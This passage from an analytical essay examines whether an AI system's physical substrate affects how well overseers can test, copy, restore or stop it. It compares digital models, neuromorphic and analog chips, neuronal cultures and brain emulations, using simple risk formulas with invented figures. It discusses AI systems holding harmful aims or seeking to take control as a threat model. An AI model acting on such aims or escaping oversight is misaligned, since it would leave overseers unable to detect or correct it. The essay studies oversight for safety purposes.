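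| Manufacturing may turn out to need specialised laboratories | Techniques in molecular biology also began in specialised laboratories and later became widely available |

The objection about timing has become stronger since 2023, because digital models now do expert work and nanowire networks are far from being able to. The reply about simulation is the most convincing of the four. As with language models, complete access to a simulated nanowire network would not be enough to explain it.

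However, the training method that Rager and Webster expect engineers to use would make it easier to correct a system by restoring earlier settings. In physics-aware training, a digital device feeds adjustable parameters into a physical system along with its normal input, and uses backpropagation to find values that work. Researchers have used this method to make crystals and microphones classify images and sounds. An operator could save the parameters as a backup and reload them later, provided the wires had not changed. Loading them into another network would not copy the system, because that network's wires would lie differently.

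Rager and Webster also report that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing has only one paragraph on the risk of misaligned AI. They recommend funding hardware researchers to work on safety because few safety researchers know the hardware well enough.

### The argument that substrate hardly matters

Hinton concludes that the most urgent question is how to ensure that digital systems never want to take control. This suggests another view, that harm depends on what a system can do, what it aims for and what people allow it to do. A chip and a piece of living tissue could in principle be alike in all three respects.

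This view fits present systems well. A digital agent with access to a company's bank account can do far more damage than a culture that plays Pong, and the main reasons are its abilities and its permissions. But substrate also affects whether an overseer can discover a harmful aim and act on the discovery. A simple model of the risk is

risk = b(1 − d)(1 − s)

where b is the chance that the system has a harmful aim, d the chance that tests reveal such an aim before the system goes into use, and s the chance that the overseer stops the system in time if they don't.

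Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally capable systems each have a 10% chance of having a harmful aim. Tests on copies of the first system reveal 80% of harmful aims, and the overseer stops half of the remaining cases in time, so the risk of harm is 1%. The second system cannot be copied, so tests reveal only 30% of harmful aims, but the overseer stops 80% of the remaining cases because the system has a single body. Its risk is therefore 1.4%. If the overseer could stop 90% of those cases, the risk would fall to 0.7%, making the second system safer.

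There is better evidence that a system that cannot be copied is harder to test than that it is easier to stop. Experiments already show that testing a neuronal culture is slow, but nobody has ever had to stop a highly capable system with a single body. If Hinton's pessimism about stopping a superintelligence is justified, testing matters even more. If s were zero for both systems, the risks would be 2% and 7%. At equal capability, the system that cannot be copied therefore seems more likely to be dangerous, though this depends on whether tests on copies reveal harmful aims.

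### Brain-like design as a route to safety

Some writers hope to make AI safe by making it resemble the human brain. Bouchard (2023), in *Biological superintelligence*, proposes creating superhuman intelligence that works much like a human brain before anyone creates artificial general intelligence (AGI) of another kind. Bouchard thinks this would avoid the problems of aligning and controlling AI entirely. The name "biological superintelligence" is misleading, because the proposal covers both software and living brains:

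- emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular people's brains
- coarser software simulations of the brain
- human brains with implants
- human brains improved by genetic engineering or other biotechnology

An operator could copy an emulation or a simulation like any other file. Bouchard's proposal is therefore about design, and it does not support the idea that a system is safer if nobody can copy it.

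Other writers distinguish an emulation from a looser imitation of the brain. In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Neuromorphic AI*, Alex_Altair and plex define the term as AI that takes most of its functionality from the human brain. They report that people consider it less safe than either an emulation or AI designed from scratch. An emulation would reproduce human values closely, and AI with a clean design might allow theoretical guarantees. Neuromorphic AI may offer neither, because its creators need to understand its workings only well enough to simulate them. "Neuromorphic" here describes how the AI works, not the chip it runs on, so the ranking does not apply to an ordinary language model on a NorthPole chip.

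The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the same three paths in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), Bostrom also considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous, for much the same reasons. He seemed undecided between the other two at first, but later implied that he would prefer AI designed from scratch to come first. He expected it to become the most powerful kind eventually, so people would have to face the danger of its arrival in any case, and developing emulations first would add another dangerous transition.

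In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also says that efforts to reach emulation first would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. He suggests that improving human intelligence first may be the most attractive path.

Eth would rather have emulations first. Emulations of careful, ethical people could think much faster than their originals and might help make the later, more powerful AI safe. Psychologists and psychiatrists would also know something about how to screen them. Eth plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as designs become messier, then rises steeply once a system is similar enough to a human to share human values.

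The disagreement can be written as an inequality. Emulation first is the safer order if

e + (1 − e)a<sub>2</sub> < a<sub>1</sub>

where e is the risk from the arrival of emulations, a<sub>1</sub> the risk from AI designed from scratch without their help, and a<sub>2</sub> the same risk with their help. With invented values of 5%, 20% and 10%, the left side is 14.5%, so emulation should come first. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the research produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of 40%. The total then rises to about 22%, and it would be better not to try. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument. It warns that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be "quite bad", because partial progress would speed up other AI.

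Emulations might also be unsafe for other reasons. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that people would understand emulations less well after modifying them, and that human nature is not always a desirable model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that overseers can see inside language models much better than emulations and will have tested them far more. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change how a person thinks, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who is drunk or insane.

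The same essay predicts that human emulation will arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and that AGI will come sooner. One emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, costing roughly $40,000 an hour. Emulation is therefore very unlikely to come before AGI, the order Eth prefers.

### Four properties behind the word "substrate"

Arguments about substrate often combine four properties that can vary separately:

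- material, such as silicon transistors, memristors or living cells
- separability, meaning whether an operator can move what the system has learned to another device
- learning in use, meaning whether the system keeps changing after its tests
- location, such as a data centre, a laboratory or a device in a user's hands

| System | Material | Separable? | Learns in use? | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
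| Ordinary language model | silicon | yes | no | data centre |
| Language model that learns from its users | silicon | yes | yes | data centre |
| Loihi 2 chip learning in a robot | silicon | yes | yes | with the user |
| Analog chip loaded from a file | memristors | mostly | no | with the user |
| Analog chip that learned by itself | memristors | only with much measurement | yes | with the user |
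| Trained neuronal culture | living cells | no | yes | laboratory |

An overseer can find out which property matters by imagining that one changes while the others stay as similar as possible. Suppose an operator simulates an analog chip's spiking network on an ordinary computer. If the simulation is accurate, the operator can now copy the network, pause it between two steps, restore it and read every voltage. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the same advantage for brain emulations, which combine the "manipulability of computational models" with biological realism. The overseer can repeat experiments on the simulated network exactly, although the network is no easier to understand in principle.

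A spiking network on Loihi 2 would gain much less from being simulated, because its weights are already exact numbers that an operator can copy. The main benefit would be better recording. The control properties therefore come mostly from separability and have little to do with resemblance to a brain.

If an operator lets a thousand copies of a digital model learn from different users, after a week the copies will differ slightly, and testing one will provide weaker evidence about the others. The operator can still copy any of them or restore last week's version, but restoring it erases what that copy has learned since. The model is still separable, but it is less predictable than overseers expect a digital system to be.

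Brain emulations show the opposite change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* explains that most demonstrations so far use frozen connections. They reproduce how neurons respond to signals but leave out the slower changes that let a brain learn. A frozen emulation would be easier to test than the brain it came from because it would not change between trials, but it could not form new memories.

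Moving an unchanged model from a data centre to a robot also affects oversight, because a thief can carry the robot away and the operator may lose contact with it. Shiller expects hardware to vary with location for economic reasons. General-purpose processors suit data centres because they can handle dozens or hundreds of requests in one batch and switch to new kinds of model. Neuromorphic chips suit robots, which need fast reactions and low power use. Rager and Webster likewise expect the move towards local devices to encourage neuromorphic hardware.

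If they are right, neuromorphic systems could be harder to control partly because of where people use them. But some neuromorphic hardware can work in a data centre. IBM's NorthPole server, for example, can serve many users at once. An overseer who knows only that a system is "neuromorphic" still has to ask about separability, learning and location.

### Whether efficiency has to cost separability

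Operators might accept a system they cannot copy if it used far less energy. Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that the brain's efficiency depends on the material it is made of. A system is "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

- people could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material
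- the description accounts for everything that researchers have found the system can do

Chirimuuta uses the example of a signalling arm to show that a code conveys less information when it depends less on its material. An arm with only two positions conveys one bit, while an arm with 16 angles that an observer can tell apart conveys four bits (log<sub>2</sub> 16). But the observer is more likely to misread the 16-angle code, and it is hard to transfer to an object that does not bend in the same way. Morse code works with light, sound or ink because it uses only the length of each signal.

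Brains had to evolve to run on little energy, so Chirimuuta expects them to use as many properties of living cells as possible, including chemical signals that artificial neural networks leave out. A system that worked equally well in other materials could not use many of those properties. Digital computers also use energy to keep irrelevant properties from interfering with their calculations, for example by running fans to remove heat.

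If the same trade-off applies to AI, an operator cannot have both the efficiency of a brain and the separability of a digital computer. But Chirimuuta defines medium independence in terms of moving a computation to a different material, while copying requires only a second device of the same kind. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to be practically medium dependent, yet two of the same design can run the same program. Most analog computers count as medium independent, since a plastic disc could replace a metal one in a mechanical calculator, but an analog chip that has learned by itself is hard to copy.

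To show that efficiency reduces separability, the argument would also have to show that the most efficient systems depend on the quirks of one particular device. Chirimuuta's reasoning gives some support to this claim, because the more fully a system uses its material, the fewer alternatives will work. It does not establish how much energy a system would save by relying on one device's quirks.

Chirimuuta also discusses philosophers who reject the starting point, such as Drayson, who argues that computation is the implementation of a formal system, so the brain's material affects how it computes but the computation itself does not depend on that material. Chirimuuta replies that this kind of independence means little if another implementation would need a data centre the size of Asia. The reply is persuasive for an overseer, because a copy that is impractical to run cannot be used for testing.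 But neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail matters, and Chirimuuta cites a greatly simplified model of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

The best counter-argument is that placing memory near the processor and using event-driven circuits save energy without making a system depend on one device's quirks. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024) add in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* that learning rules which use only local information can run in parallel on little power. The gears to ascension suggests that computing in memory would be enough to get the benefits Hinton imagines from his proposal.

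A system can be energy-efficient even if its software can be separated from its hardware. By Kashif and colleagues' figures, the Loihi 2 chip classifies handwritten digits with far less energy than a graphics processor, and it still stores its weights as exact bits, which can be copied. The task is tiny, so the saving may be much smaller for a capable system. Giving up separability also does not guarantee efficiency. What a neuronal culture learns cannot be separated from its cells, yet the culture and its life support use far more energy than either chip on a similar task.

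Chirimuuta's conclusion also applies only to human-like AGI, including consciousness and understanding. It does not rule out a different kind of intelligence in digital systems. Since digital models already do expert work, an operator who needs a capable system does not have to wait for one that depends on living cells.

If an analog chip saves energy by adapting to its own devices, the operator may be able to recover some separability by using part of that energy to measure the chip's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a digital chip uses 100 units of energy per task and an analog one uses 1. If measuring all the analog chip's weights takes 5,000 units and the operator does this after every 1,000 tasks, the average rises to 6 units per task. The analog chip would still use 94% less energy than the digital one, and the operator would have regular, approximate backups. Nobody can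 yet make such a backup of a neuronal culture.
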